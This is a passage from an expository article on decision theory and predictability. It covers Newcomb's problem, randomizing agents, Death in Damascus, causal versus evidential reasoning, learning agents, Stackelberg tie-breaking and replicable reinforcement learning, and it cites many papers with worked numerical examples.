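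A rule against mixing is hard to state in terms of probabilities. One commenter suggests filling the box only for agents who one-box with probability 1. The reply is that an agent always has some chance of dying before it decides, so none would qualify. If that is right, the predictor never fills the box, and everyone should two-box. A revised proposal sets a threshold instead, filling the box for agents who one-box with probability above 99.95%. An agent that controls its probabilities very precisely could then two-box just under 0.05% of the time and gain almost 50 cents on average.

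Nozick's wording avoids this difficulty because it is about conscious randomizing, and a heart attack isn't a decision to randomize. With a predictor that fills the box with probability p, the difficulty hardly matters, since a one-in-a-million chance of taking both boxes by accident lowers your expected winnings by about a dollar.

### What the agent and the predictor each control

*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) argues that one-boxers and two-boxers have different games in mind. In the first game, the predictor fixes how accurate it will be about each act, you choose only how often you take one box, and one-boxing is best. In the second, you choose how often you take one box independently of the prediction, the predictor chooses only how often to predict each act, and two-boxing is best.

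They prove that an agent that mixes can't be playing both games at once. Suppose the predictor is right with probability α, which is above one half, whichever act you take. If your act is independent of the prediction, the odds that you one-box must be the same after either prediction:

αp / ((1 − α)(1 − p)) = (1 − α)p / (α(1 − p))

If p is neither 0 nor 1, you can cancel p and 1 − p, which leaves α² = (1 − α)². That requires α = 1/2, so for an independent agent facing a better predictor, p must be 0 or 1.

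A predictor that can't foresee how your coin will land therefore can't be 90% accurate for both results. If p is 0.75 and the predictor fills the box, it is right whenever the coin lands on "one box" and wrong whenever it lands on "both". You change the predictor's accuracy by choosing p.

Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question has no answer until someone says which game you are playing. Neal objects that the second game discards the problem's defining feature, that the predictor has some skill. This is a good objection for people who don't decide by flipping a coin. Your education may influence both your act and the prediction, so the two can be correlated even though neither affects the other. The outcome of a fair coin flip has no such common cause with the prediction, so the proof still applies to it.

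Mixing has no advantage in either game. Your expected winnings change at a constant rate as p rises, so the best p is at one end unless that rate is zero. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), a learning agent plays a version of the first game with $10 in the closed box and $1 in the open one. The agent learned to one-box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and to two-box when it was below. At exactly 55%, the rate is zero and every p earns the same, so you couldn't predict how often the agent one-boxes from knowing that it had learned the best policy. With the usual amounts of money, this tie occurs at an accuracy of 50.05%.

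*A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* (Weber 2016) makes Nozick's rule part of a game. The predictor promises to fill the box only if you are certain to one-box, and you believe there is some chance that it can see your strategy and then change the contents. If you mix, one-boxing with probability p, the contents are the same as if you two-boxed, but you collect the extra $1,000 less often. Two-boxing therefore beats every mix by an average of p × $1,000. If you care only about average winnings, one-boxing is better than two-boxing when you think the chance that the predictor can change the contents is above 0.1% ($1,000 divided by $1,000,000). At exactly 0.1% the two acts tie, and Weber breaks the tie in favor of one-boxing. Because you never mix, the predictor can always be right.

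This result depends on what the predictor wants. In Weber's model, the predictor suffers a loss whenever it breaks its promise, so it has a reason to punish randomizing. A predictor that cared only about being right would fill the box for an agent that one-boxes with probability p = 0.75, and an agent that knew this could ignore the threat. The model also includes a chance that the predictor changes the contents after the agent has settled on a strategy, which the standard problem rules out.

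### Coins a predictor can foresee

A computer's ordinary random numbers are *pseudo-random*, meaning a formula produces them from a seed. A predictor that copies both an agent and its seed can run the copy to see which action the agent will randomly pick, much as Karvonen and colleagues' checker did with a language model's tokens. An agent facing such a predictor does best not to randomize.

People can also randomize in their heads. Neal's example is to take one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. You probably don't know whether they do until you add them, so to you it is as good as a coin toss, but anyone with your number can add them first.

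A physical device is safer, but how it works matters less than what the predictor knows when it fills the box. Pseudo-random numbers are as good as a coin if the agent gets the seed afterwards from something the predictor can't foresee. A quantum device is useless if its maker loaded it with a list of numbers and gave the predictor a copy. *Where quantum and quantum-like methods earn their place in behavioural-trial analysis* (2026) recommends devices that guard against this with a Bell test, which looks for correlations that a prepared list couldn't produce. It also describes a public service that publishes random values. An agent in Newcomb's problem could use a value published after the predictor has acted, but not an earlier one.

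Even a perfect quantum coin may not remove the problem. Aaronson argues in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* that the predictor only needs to calculate your probabilities. That is enough if the predictor fills the box with probability p, where p is your probability of one-boxing, because you then have the usual reason to one-box. But if it fills the box whenever p is above one half, knowing p exactly isn't enough.

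The predictor also has to find out what p is. In a class discussion recorded in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, a student suggests simulating someone many times and counting their choices, and Aaronson asks what happens if you can't repeat the trial. His later paper *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* explores whether some physical events might be so unpredictable that we can't even assign them known probabilities. Rules that depend on p wouldn't work on a person whose choices were like that. Repeating the trial is usually easy with a program. A predictor that runs a copy of the program 100 times with fresh random numbers can estimate p with a standard error of at most five percentage points.

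### Can anyone predict an AI agent that has a coin?

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* holds that artificial agents can almost always randomize independently in practice. However, language models need help to do so. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, asked six models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities ranging from 1% to 99%. When the models reasoned before answering and the probabilities were unequal, four chose the more likely letter every time, and the other two did so almost every time. If such a model decided to one-box with probability 0.75, it would almost always one-box, and a predictor that knew this would almost never be wrong.

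Showing the models their earlier choices made their later ones easier to predict. When Foster told Gemma 4 to choose evenly between two letters ten times in a row, it chose each letter exactly five times in all 48 sequences. Anyone who had noticed this pattern and watched the first nine choices could have predicted the tenth with certainty.

With a tool that supplied random numbers, all six models matched the stated probabilities about as closely as chance allows. But in a separate game where being predictable costs money, some of them often didn't use the tool. To predict such a model, you would first have to predict whether it will use the tool.

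In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues ask whether it is worth predicting an AI agent if you can learn only the probabilities of its actions. In their example, Alice can lend $100,000 to a robot that acts for Bob. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob gain $20,000 each, and if it defects, Bob keeps Alice's money. Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot first.

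If the simulation reveals exactly what the robot will do, both people can end up better off. If it reveals only the robot's probabilities, Bob can send a robot that cooperates 83.5% of the time, just above the 83.3% at which Alice breaks even. This is the same strategy as choosing p = t in Newcomb's problem. Alice then gains only about $200 on average by trusting the robot, less than the simulation costs, so she has no reason to simulate. In the only equilibrium, she refuses to lend.

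The model assumes that Alice breaks ties in Bob's favor. Kovařík and colleagues point out that she might break them against him to encourage better behavior, but Bob could get around this by making the robot slightly more cooperative. It works better to give Alice a safer, less profitable way to lend, because the robot then has to cooperate more than 88% of the time to get the full loan. Both Alice and Bob can then profit if simulating the robot is cheap enough.

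Randomizing limits how well anyone can predict an AI agent's act, but it doesn't stop them from predicting the agent's probabilities. If an agent chooses one of the two options with probability 0.75, even the best forecast leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about its choice, and learning more about the agent won't reduce that.

Randomizing also makes a predictor's record hard to interpret. Suppose a predictor knows every agent's p exactly and fills the box whenever p is above one half. If all the agents choose p = 0.51, it will be right only 51% of the time. *Cheating Omega* points out that the next agent couldn't tell whether the predictor had become worse or the earlier agents had randomized. If the same predictor instead filled the box with probability p, agents who understood the rule and wanted the money would one-box every time, and the predictor would never be wrong about them.

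## When being predicted is what harms the agent

In Newcomb's problem, being predictable can make you rich if the predictor expects you to one-box. In some other problems, every correct prediction harms you, so settling on an act gives you a reason to do something else.

### An appointment with Death

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) discusses an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death is surprised to see him there, because their appointment is in Aleppo the next day. Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow", and the man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him.

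Now suppose the man knows how Death works. Weeks in advance, Death predicts with high reliability where the man will be and writes that city in an appointment book. The man dies if he is in that city on the day and survives if he is in the other.

Suppose you are in his place and your life is worth $1,000 to you. Let q be your probability that Death will be in Damascus. Causal decision theory treats Death's location as fixed because you can't affect it, so staying in Damascus is worth $1,000 × (1 − q) and fleeing to Aleppo is worth $1,000 × q.

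If you expect to stay, you should also expect Death to be in Damascus, so fleeing looks better. But once you expect to flee, staying looks better. Evidential decision theory doesn't reverse its preference this way. If Death is never wrong, it rates the two cities equally, because you are certain to die in either one.

Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, explains that a causal reasoner's swings can die out, depending on how much it revises its expectations at each step. Let p be your probability of staying, and assume q = p because Death predicts you so well. One simple rule for revising p after comparing the cities is

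new p = p + k(1 − 2p)

where 1 − 2p is the advantage of staying, as a fraction of the value of your life, and k is how strongly you react to it. With k = 1, a p of 0.9 becomes 0.1, then 0.9 again, and so on forever. With k = 0.9, p goes from 0.9 to 0.18, 0.76 and 0.30, and the swings gradually shrink. With k = 0.25, it moves steadily toward one half, through 0.7, 0.6 and 0.55. At one half you are indifferent between the cities and have no reason to revise p any further. Philosophers call this a *deliberational equilibrium*.

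The balance point isn't always one half. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, add a $1 fare to Aleppo, which moves it to p = 0.5005, because fleeing is worth a dollar only if Death is slightly more likely to be in Damascus. A $200 fare would move it to 0.6.

In another problem, you are deciding whether to shoot a despot. A fifth of people have a brain lesion that makes them both more willing to shoot and certain to miss. Hitting is worth 10, missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. If you put your chance of having the lesion at 20%, shooting is worth 2 on average, so you lean toward shooting. But two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so leaning toward shooting is evidence that you have it and would miss. You are indifferent when your chance of having the lesion is 25%, which happens when you are about 32% likely to shoot.

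The philosopher Andy Egan, who devised an earlier version of this problem, thinks that shooting is clearly irrational and that causal theory is wrong to recommend it. Armendt replies that Egan's intuition comes from stopping deliberation after one step. Once you expect not to shoot, you have reason to think that you lack the lesion and would hit.

### Can a predictor foresee the pick?

At the balance point, causal theory rates both cities equally, so something outside the theory has to settle which one you go to. Frank Arntzenius holds that a rational person is always at the balance point when deciding, and acts on a mixed decision. The philosopher James Joyce argues that you must use all free information before acting, which takes you to the balance point, and that you can then pick either city. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that Arntzenius's proposal relies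 on a wrong way of calculating expected utility, and tentatively defends Joyce's.

Armendt doesn't think an agent has to reach the balance. If it runs out of time, he thinks it should do whatever looks best at that moment. To predict such an agent, you would need to know when it stopped thinking. For example, with k = 1 and p = 0.9, an agent that acts immediately flees, while one that revises its expectations once stays. Armendt's advice for anyone who recognizes such a problem is to "just pick".

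In *On Dicing with Death*, Yucheng Lu doubts that Death could foresee which city you would pick. Lu argues that even a perfect simulation of your deliberation would end with your reasons balanced between the two cities, and that your past behavior wouldn't help Death predict your pick because you have never been in this situation before.

This argument shows that nobody can foresee a pick by copying your reasons alone. But picks also have causes, and a predictor can learn them. The shoppers, for example, favored the rightmost stockings without knowing it. If you always break ties alphabetically, Death can use that rule to predict your pick. Habits also carry over from one situation to another. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) mentions an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by predicting people's moves from their earlier ones and from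 other players' data. The program had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

Soares and Levinstein assume that the agent decides by flipping a mental coin whose result Death can foresee. With the $1 fare, the agent flees just under half the time. It dies whether it stays or flees, and when it flees it also wastes the dollar.

The agent could also lose money. The LessWrong article *Death in Damascus* describes a bookie who sells a $1 ticket that pays $11 if the agent survives. When the agent thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, the ticket is worth about $5.50 under causal decision theory whichever city the agent goes to, so the agent buys it. If Death foresees the agent's choice, the ticket never pays.

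### Paying for a coin

In "Dicing with Death" (2014), Arif Ahmed describes a merchant who, for a small fee, will toss a coin to decide where you go. Death can't foresee how the coin will land, but can foresee where you will go if you don't buy the toss. It seems obvious that you should pay, because doing so raises your chance of survival from nearly zero to one half.

Causal theory never recommends paying for the coin. Suppose the fee is $1 and both cities are free to reach. Whatever q is, the values of staying and fleeing add up to $1,000, so the better option is worth at least $500. The coin sends you to each city half the time, so paying for it is worth $500 minus the fee, or $499.

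In a blog post that shares Ahmed's title, *Dicing with death*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that this counts against causal theory only if Death can foresee what you do when you are undecided. Schwarz compares four cases. In dollars, the average results are:

| What Death can foresee | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the pick nor the coin | $500 | $499 |
| Only the coin | $500 | $0 |
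| Only the pick | $0 | $499 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

A causal agent picks a city in every row. An evidential agent buys the coin whenever Death can't foresee it. When Death can foresee only the coin, the evidential agent in Schwarz's account decides on a city and dies there. That seems too pessimistic, because this agent considers the two cities equally deadly and so, like the causal agent, has to pick between them. If Death can't foresee picks, the evidential agent should survive half the time.

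Schwarz argues that causal theory doesn't recommend indecision after all in Ahmed's case, where Death can foresee only the pick. An undecided agent is sure to die, so by the causal calculation either city looks better than staying undecided. But no choice is stable. Deciding on a city makes the other city look better, and deciding to buy the coin makes it look better to skip the fee and go straight to Aleppo.

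Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd. Suppose you had to give up both arms, instead of a dollar, to toss the coin. If you are sure you will toss it, Death is equally likely to be in either city, so you could go straight to Aleppo with the same chance of survival and keep your arms.

Schwarz acknowledges in a later post that having no stable choice is a problem for anyone who wants decision theory to guide an agent. Suppose Death predicts your choice of city correctly only 60% of the time, but Death's sister immediately kills anyone who ends up unsure what they will do. You should apparently commit to one of the cities, which gives you a 40% chance of surviving, even though neither is a stable choice.

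Lu defends causal theory with two penalty kicks. In the first, a goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties watches your muscles and face until you shoot. A gadget that randomizes your direction at the last moment is clearly worth using, even though it leaves a small scar. In the second, the goalkeeper picks a side when you step onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu argues that the gadget is useless here because the goalkeeper has already decided, and that Death is like the second goalkeeper.

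But this goalkeeper also saves 99% of penalties from kickers who decide for themselves, while kickers who use the gadget should score about half the time. Someone who thinks you should pay for Ahmed's coin will want the gadget too, so the comparison only restates the disagreement. Lu grants that causal reasoners would do badly against Death, but blames the situation rather than the theory.

In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon suggests that a causal reasoner who dislikes risk could avoid some of the choices that critics find irrational in unstable problems. Solomon concedes that Ahmed's example shows this can't be the whole answer.

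Soares and Levinstein think causal theory overlooks a real dependence. If Death predicts you by running your decision procedure, or something close to it, then the procedure's output determines both where you go and where Death waits. Under their *functional decision theory*, you choose as if you were setting that output everywhere the procedure runs. The theory recommends buying the coin, which is worth $499 when the alternative is certain death. If no coin is for sale and the trip to Aleppo costs $1, it recommends staying, because you will die in either city and staying saves the dollar. Someone who knew you followed this theory could predict both decisions, but not how the coin would land.

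They also describe a case where no randomizing is needed. You can now also climb Mount Olympus, for $1,001. Surviving there is worth −$1 after the cost of the climb, but if Death meets you there, you get to talk with the gods, which makes the trip worth $500 overall. A causal agent treats Death's location as fixed, and wherever Death is, each city is better than Olympus, so the agent goes to one of the cities and dies with nothing. Functional and evidential agents climb the mountain, where Death is waiting as predicted, and get the $500.

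Functional theory is unfinished, as Soares and Levinstein say. It needs an account of what would be true if a fixed procedure produced a different output from the one it does, and of when two procedures are similar enough to count as the same.

### Two boxes for a dollar each

Causal theorists can say that the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. That reply is harder to make about a sale Oesterheld and Conitzer describe, because the buyer can decline to buy and lose nothing.

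A seller offers two boxes, B₁ and B₂, for $1 each, and you can buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that you were predicted not to buy, and you both know that these predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box you buy has only a 25% chance of containing the money, so it is worth 75 cents on average. You would lose an average of 25 cents by buying it, so an evidential agent buys nothing.

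A causal agent treats the contents as fixed. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be its probabilities that the seller predicted it would buy nothing, B₁ or B₂. Then

P(money in B₁) + P(money in B₂) = (p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀

The probabilities that the two boxes contain $3 add up to at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of one half or more. That box seems worth at least $1.50, and the agent buys it, expecting to gain at least 50 cents. As soon as it has paid, it takes its own choice into account and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

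A causal agent will even pay to avoid the sale. Suppose the sale is on Tuesday, and on Monday the seller offers to cancel it for 20 cents. The agent knows it will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays. It could have kept its 20 cents by refusing both offers, but it can't commit on Monday to refusing on Tuesday.

Since a causal agent always buys a box, the seller could predict which one half the time by guessing. With any higher accuracy, the seller can profit on average by adjusting the prize. With an accuracy of 55%, for example, a prize of $2.10 makes one of the boxes look worth at least $1.05, but the box the agent buys is worth only $0.945 on average. Being hard to predict therefore doesn't protect the agent unless the seller can do no better than guessing.

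### What a coin changes in the sale

If the buyer chooses a box by tossing a fair coin whose result the seller can't foresee, and the seller still fills one box, the buyer gains 50 cents on average. But standard causal theory never requires the toss, because when the contents are fixed, choosing at random can't do better on average than buying the better box. If the two boxes look equally good, a causal agent can break the tie by always buying B₁, which the seller can foresee.

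*Ratificationism*, a stricter version of causal theory, requires a choice that still looks best once you know you have made it. Buying B₁, buying B₂ and buying nothing all fail this test. If you know you will buy one box, the money is probably in the other, and if you know you will buy nothing, it is probably in both. If you can also toss a coin whose outcome the predictor can't foresee, using it to choose a box is the only option that passes, so a ratificationist tosses it and makes money.

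The seller can respond by leaving both boxes empty whenever it predicts that you will toss the coin, which doesn't require predicting how the coin will land. Now the toss fails the test too, because if you know you will toss the coin, you would rather keep your dollar. Ratificationism then recommends nothing. A standard causal agent may refuse to buy if it thinks the seller expected a toss, since both boxes are then probably empty.

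A seller who can watch the buyer does even better by emptying the boxes if the buyer tosses a coin. The toss now *causes* the loss, so a causal agent won't use the coin. It goes back to buying a box predictably and loses money on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the sale a "devastating counterexample" to standard causal theory, but mention a modification that avoids the loss. The agent considers several probability distributions and judges each option by the distribution under which that option does worst. Each box is probably empty under at least one distribution, so the agent buys neither. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that earns $1,000 more under every distribution. The agent is also easy to predict, but it doesn't lose money in this sale as a result.

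### Agents that learn from their payoffs

A learning program may have no decision theory. It can record how much reward each act has brought and take the more rewarding acts more often. What it learns depends on whether the predictor foresees each act or only reads the program's policy.

In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor foresees each act, the program earns $1,000,000 by one-boxing and $1,000 by two-boxing. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that simple learners took the act with the highest expected utility in this problem.

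In 2021, James Bell and colleagues studied payoffs that depend on the agent's policy. For example, a predictor might fill the box with the same probability that the program one-boxes. A program that keeps trying both acts will then drift toward two-boxing, much as an agent that minimizes regret does, because two-boxing earns $1,000 more. But the program would earn far more if it always one-boxed.

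Bell and colleagues proved that learners of this kind can settle on a policy only if every action it takes is among the best, given how the environment responds to that policy. Ratificationists impose the same requirement as part of a theory of rationality, but here it follows from the learning process. In this version of Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing meets the requirement, so the program can't settle on the policy that would earn the most.

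Suppose that in Death in Damascus, Death runs a separate copy of the program each day, with fresh random numbers, and waits wherever the copy goes. If the program stays in Damascus, it survives with probability 1 − p, where p is its probability of staying there. The only policy it can settle on is p = 1/2, which lets it survive half the time, and it can reach that policy by shifting its probabilities gradually. A program that nearly always chooses the city with the better survival record keeps switching instead, because each city becomes deadly once the program favors it. But if Death foresees every act, the program's survival rate is zero in both cities, and its payoffs give it no reason to prefer any policy.

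A policy that meets the requirement always exists if payoffs change smoothly with the policy, but Bell and colleagues showed that a learner may be unable to settle on it. Suppose, for example, that a program chooses between A, B and C, and the environment draws a prediction from the program's probabilities of choosing each. The program gets $2 for matching the prediction, $3 for being one step ahead of it (B if the prediction is A, C if it is B, or A if it is C), and nothing otherwise. Choosing each option a third of the time makes all three worth about $1.67, and no other policy meets the requirement.

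If the program drifts slightly toward A, then A becomes a little more profitable than average, B more profitable still, and C less profitable. The program moves further toward A, then to B, then to C, and back to A, without settling. An observer who knows only which policy meets the requirement would expect an even three-way split at any moment, but someone who has watched the program go through this cycle a few times can often predict its next choice.

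Language models can also reason explicitly about such problems. In 2024, Oesterheld and others tested models on a large set of questions about Newcomb-like problems and found that the more capable ones tended to favor evidential decision theory. A model that reasons this way should refuse to buy either box and should pay for Ahmed's coin. It may need the coin, because the models Foster tested were poor at randomizing without a tool.

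## Removing ties so that behavior becomes predictable

An agent facing Death gains by being hard to predict, but usually nobody benefits when an agent's choice among equal options is a surprise. When two robots meet in a corridor, for example, each does better if it knows which way the other will swerve. You can make an indifferent agent predictable by rewarding it for taking one particular option or by having it follow a known tie-breaking rule. If you can do neither, you can still plan for the choice that would hurt you most.

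### Paying to break a tie

Suppose roadworks have made the motorway and the river road to the airport take the same time, and you'd like your friend to see the view from the river road. If your friend knows the times are equal and cares only about time and money, offering them one cent to take the river road is enough.

A cent won't settle a near-tie. Without the roadworks, the motorway takes 30 minutes and the river road 31. Say your friend values time at 50 cents a minute and can misjudge the difference by up to two minutes either way. The motorway may then look up to three minutes faster, so you have to offer more than $1.50 to be sure of the river road. In general, if an option is worse by a margin m and the agent misjudges differences by up to e, the bonus b has to satisfy

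b > m + e

A friend who also shrugs off losses of up to five minutes would need another $2.50.

Paying for the option that is already better costs less, because b then only has to exceed e − m. Any payment over 50 cents ensures that a friend without that tolerance takes the motorway. Training a language model for wider margins is similar, since it increases the lead of whichever word already scores highest.

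The bonus must also depend on something that differs between the tied options. If you pay the walker on the grid a cent for each block east, all 184,756 shortest routes stay tied, because each has ten eastward blocks. If you pay only for eastward blocks among the first ten he walks, the best route is ten blocks east and then ten blocks north.

Paying someone to break a tie doesn't always work. A small bonus may not sway someone who can't compare the options, like the person choosing between Rome and the Alps. And if you break a tie by offering one cent, somebody else can reverse the choice by offering two cents for the other option.

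### Optimistic and pessimistic planning

In a *Stackelberg game*, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, and the other (the follower) sees it and responds. The leader therefore has to predict the follower's response, including when the follower is indifferent between several options.

Suppose a shop wants to buy a farmer's harvest. It commits to paying a low price with probability p and a high price otherwise. The farmer knows p but has to decide where to sell before learning the price. The table gives the shop's profit, then the farmer's:

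| | Farmer sells to the shop | Farmer sells at the market |
|---|---|---|
| Shop pays the low price | $800, $0 | $0, $100 |
| Shop pays the high price | $600, $200 | $0, $100 |

Selling to the shop earns the farmer $200 × (1 − p) on average. The shop wants p to be high, but if p is above one half, the farmer goes to the market. At exactly one half, the farmer is indifferent, and the shop makes $700 on average if the farmer sells to it and nothing otherwise.

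In the *strong Stackelberg solution*, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, so the shop chooses p = 0.5 and expects $700. In the *weak Stackelberg solution*, the follower breaks ties against the leader. The shop can then make $698 with p = 0.49 or $699.80 with p = 0.499, but it makes nothing with p = 0.5. Since the shop can always gain by moving p closer to 0.5, it has no best choice, and the weak solution doesn't exist here.

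Theorists usually prefer the strong solution, partly because the leader can change its strategy very slightly, losing almost nothing, and make the follower strictly prefer the response the leader wants. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) gives this standard defense. The shop makes such a change when it chooses 0.499.

Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir showed that the defense is right about what the leader can earn in almost all games. But *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that the leader's strategy is often fragile. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the leader has a single optimal strategy under the strong solution. The follower has only one best response if that strategy is a single action, but if it is a mix, the follower has another best response that is worse for the leader.

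This happens because a leader that mixes does best by pushing the follower to the point of switching, as the shop does by raising p to one half. The result also weakens the objection that exact ties are too rare to matter, because a leader that optimizes against the follower can create a tie even though random payoffs almost never tie by themselves.

### Ties that a small change can't settle

Researchers have used Stackelberg games to schedule security patrols at airports and ports. The defender decides how often to guard each target, and an attacker who has watched the patrols chooses where to strike. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) shows that the defender can't always get the attack it wants by changing its strategy slightly.

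In one of their examples, a single patrol covers either targets 1, 2 and 3 together, with probability c, or target 4. A successful attack on target k, for the first three targets, gains the attacker k points, and a failed one loses k. The attacker's average gain is therefore

k(1 − 2c)

Of these three targets, the attacker does best with target 3 if c is below 0.5 and with target 1 if c is above 0.5. Target 2 is never strictly best, and it ties with the other two only at c = 0.5.

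The defender wants the attacker to choose target 2, where stopping the attack earns the defender 100 points and failing to stop it loses none. The strong solution therefore sets c to one half, which gives the defender 50 points on average if the attacker chooses target 2. But the attacker does equally well by choosing target 1 or 3, which gives the defender zero on average, and any small change in c makes one of those two strictly better for the attacker than target 2. The defender can secure at most about 8.8 points, by setting c slightly above 9/14 so that the attacker prefers target 4.

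Guo and colleagues also generated random games in ten larger settings. The defender's payoff in the strong solution was higher than the defender could secure in 18% to 38% of the games, depending on the setting. In 4% to 14%, a different strategy would have secured more. The problem largely disappears if patrols can skip any stop on their route, because the defender can then make one target more tempting without affecting the others.

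A leader may also want the follower to randomize. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) gives an example in which a leader who dislikes risk does best if the follower takes each of two options half the time. The follower is willing to do that when the options tie, but if the leader makes either option slightly better for the follower, the follower takes it every time. Similarly, paying an indifferent agent a fixed bonus for one option can get you that option, but not an even mix.

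### Leaving room for error

The shop's choice of p = 0.499 is safe only if the farmer cares about 20 cents, which is all the farmer gains by selling to the shop instead of the market. A farmer who doesn't mind losing 20 cents may go to the market and leave the shop with nothing.

In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) have the leader plan for its worst outcome among the responses that leave the follower less than δ short of its best payoff. If the farmer might accept losses of up to $10, the shop has to make its offer worth $110, so it lowers p to 0.45 and makes $690. That is $10 less than in the strong solution, but the shop can now predict the sale.

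Gan and colleagues prove that this loss is at most proportional to δ when δ is small, provided the leader can make each possible response strictly best by some margin. The patrol example fails that condition because of target 2. A robust solution always exists, unlike the weak solution, but it is much harder to compute than the strong one. Even approximating it closely is NP-hard, so probably no fast method works for every game.

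### Going through the actions in a fixed order

Batch-invariant software makes a language model's answers repeatable by always adding numbers in the same order. A planning program can similarly go through its possible actions in a fixed order and take the first one that is good enough. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, use the rule

take the first action a with Q(a) ≥ Q* − r

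where Q(a) is the program's estimate of the action's value, Q* is the highest such estimate and r is the tolerance. At r = 0 this is ordinary planning, which takes the action with the highest estimate.

They tested the rule on a chain of eight steps. At each step, one action succeeds 52% of the time and the other 48%, and the program earns a reward of 1 only if all eight steps succeed. In each of 500 runs, the program estimated the success rates from 40 fresh trials per action. They ran a similar test on a five-by-five grid, where the program moves right or up and the better direction alternates from square to square:

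| | Ordinary planning | With a tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Different policies on the chain | 168 | 12 (r = 0.03) |
| Different policies on the grid | 465 | 56 (r = 0.02) |
| Different routes on the grid | 64 | 5 (r = 0.02) |
| Share of runs with the most common route | 9.2% | 89.0% |

The chain has 2⁸ = 256 possible policies, and ordinary planning produced about two thirds of them. With the tolerance, an observer who knew the rule could have predicted the program's route across the grid in nearly nine runs out of ten.

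The chain result looks less impressive when you compare the tolerance with the expected reward. Even the best policy completes all eight steps only about 0.5% of the time, so at the first step the tolerance of r = 0.03 is larger than the whole expected reward. The rule did no harm because the fixed order listed the better action first. If the order had started with an action that always fails, the program would have taken it at the first step. The theorem limits the loss to r times the number of steps, plus an allowance for estimation error, but here that limit is at least 0.24, which is too large to be useful.

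A fixed tolerance r can also create a new near-tie. If an action falls short of the best by almost exactly r, small errors in the data determine whether it counts as good enough. Zhang and colleagues therefore draw r at random from a range that is wide compared with the errors, so that r probably isn't close to any action's true shortfall.

With S states, A actions and H steps, there are at most SAH shortfalls. They divide the range of r into at most SAH + 1 intervals, and all values of r within an interval give the same policy, except those very close to a shortfall. So if the program can test any action in any state, all its runs very probably end with one of at most SAH + 1 policies. For a 30-step chain like the one in the experiment, the limit is 1,801 of about a billion possible policies, which lowers a predictor's maximum uncertainty from 30 bits to about 11. If the predictor also knows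 r and the environment, it can usually work out the exact policy.

A program that learns by acting may be unable to reach some states often enough to study them. For this case, Zhang and colleagues prove that a list of on the order of S²AH² policies is enough to cover the final policy. If every policy the program tries while learning must also be predictable, the number of possible sequences of policies is at most on the order of S³AH³. They also prove that no sufficiently accurate and reliable method can guarantee a list much shorter than SAH/3, so guaranteeing a single policy is generally impossible.

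These guarantees require much more data. The amount grows as a power of 1/δ, where δ is now the acceptable probability of failure, while for ordinary methods it grows in proportion to log(1/δ). Cutting δ from 1% to 0.01% doubles the logarithm but multiplies 1/δ by 100, and higher powers of 1/δ by more.

### Agreeing on a rule without shared names

Breaking ties by a fixed order doesn't help if two agents have different names for the same actions. Other-play avoids conventions that depend on names, and it made Hanabi agents better partners by relabeling the colors during training. But Treutlein and colleagues show with a simple game that it can still leave a tie.

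Two players each pull one of two levers, in two rounds. They gain a point when they pull the same lever and lose one when they don't. They have no common names for the levers, so in the first round they can only guess. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Either convention earns an average total of half a point over the two rounds. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they lose half a point on average.

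Separate training runs learned the two conventions about equally often. When Treutlein and colleagues paired players from different runs, the average score was −0.03.

They then added a tie-breaking rule. Each team trains several policies, scores them with the same randomly generated function, and keeps the one with the highest score. Before scoring, the method replaces each lever's name with a number based on when the lever first appeared in the game, so a team's names for its levers don't affect the result. The average rose to 0.14 when each team chose from two policies, and to 0.50, the best possible, when it chose from eight. A team with only two policies has about a one-in-two chance of learning the same convention twice, and then it can't choose the other.

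Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge a serious limitation of the method, which is that both teams have to agree on the scoring function in advance, although the aim was to let agents cooperate without first agreeing on arbitrary conventions. Most people would probably repeat a choice that had just worked, but only four of the 20 random functions favored repeating. With the other 16, the agents would coordinate perfectly with each other but fail with a person who repeats.

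A shared preference for simple policies might lead both teams to repeat without a prior agreement. Adding levers can also remove the tie. With ten levers, a player who switches has nine others to choose from, so repeating is the only convention that reliably works.

In another game, the policies that score highest under other-play all seem unsuitable for strangers. After a mismatch, these policies require one particular player to switch levers while the other repeats, but nothing in the situation makes it obvious which player should switch. It would make more sense for both players to choose at random, but that policy scores lower under other-play, so a tie-breaking rule can't select it.

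### Who knows the rule?

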